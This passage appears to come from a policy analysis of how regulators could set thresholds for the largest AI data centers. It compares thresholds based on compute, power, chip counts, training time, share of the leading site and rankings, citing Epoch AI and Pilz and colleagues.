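Ordinary legislation and slow agencies are poorly suited to growth this fast. The interim numbers in Executive Order 14110 stayed in place for almost 15 months, and a record that doubles every seven months grows more than fourfold in that time. The rate is uncertain because Epoch AI's simulations of errors in its data gave growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, which means doubling every 10 months to every five.

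The size of the largest sites also grows in steps. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expected QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion to reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more. An agency that set its threshold during a year of little growth could find it badly out of date a few months later.

New chips can have the same effect on much smaller sites. A 100-megawatt facility filled with Rubin GPUs would have about 290,000 H100-equivalents at FP8, enough for eighth place in the June ranking, but about 135,000 at FP16, too few for the top ten.

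A megawatt threshold lasts somewhat longer. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the fifth-largest site had 636 megawatts of IT power at the end of November 2026, and the fifth-largest planned site is due to have 1,531 when complete in 2027. A threshold that covers five sites today would have to rise to about 2.4 times its current level by 2028 to cover only five of the listed sites. However, outside estimates of power are too rough to settle which site is tenth.

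The number of chips changes slowest. Pilz and colleagues found that chip counts in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025, while total speed grew by a factor of 2.5. But a threshold of 85,000 chips would cover Zhangbei and Horinger, which are far from the ten largest by speed.

A definition based on the time needed to train a leading model would instead catch fewer sites over time if training runs grow faster than the sites. Pilz and colleagues cite 4.2-fold annual growth in the largest training runs. If this continues while the largest sites grow 3.3-fold a year, those sites will need about a quarter longer each year to train a leading model. To keep covering the same sites, a legislator would have to lengthen the reasonable period by about a quarter a year and keep updating the 5 × 10²⁶ figure.

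A threshold set as a share of the leader needs the fewest changes. At 28 per cent, it covers ten or eleven sites on each date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. At 18 per cent, the count is less steady, rising from 15 sites at the end of 2025 to 20 in June 2026 and 21 at the end of that year. Any share would stop working soon after the pattern of competition changed, because if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, its site would be the only one covered.

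A legislator could also replace the fixed capacity threshold with a ranking, such as "the ten sites with the greatest peak capacity on 1 January". The wording would never need updating, but owners can't tell where they rank without knowing everyone else's capacity. An agency would first need a register with a lower threshold, from which it could publish the ranking. A register with a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s at FP8 would have had 34 entries in June 2026, enough to rank the top twenty. It would be expected to have 43 by the end of the year, and the agency could keep the same threshold for several years if it accepted a longer list.
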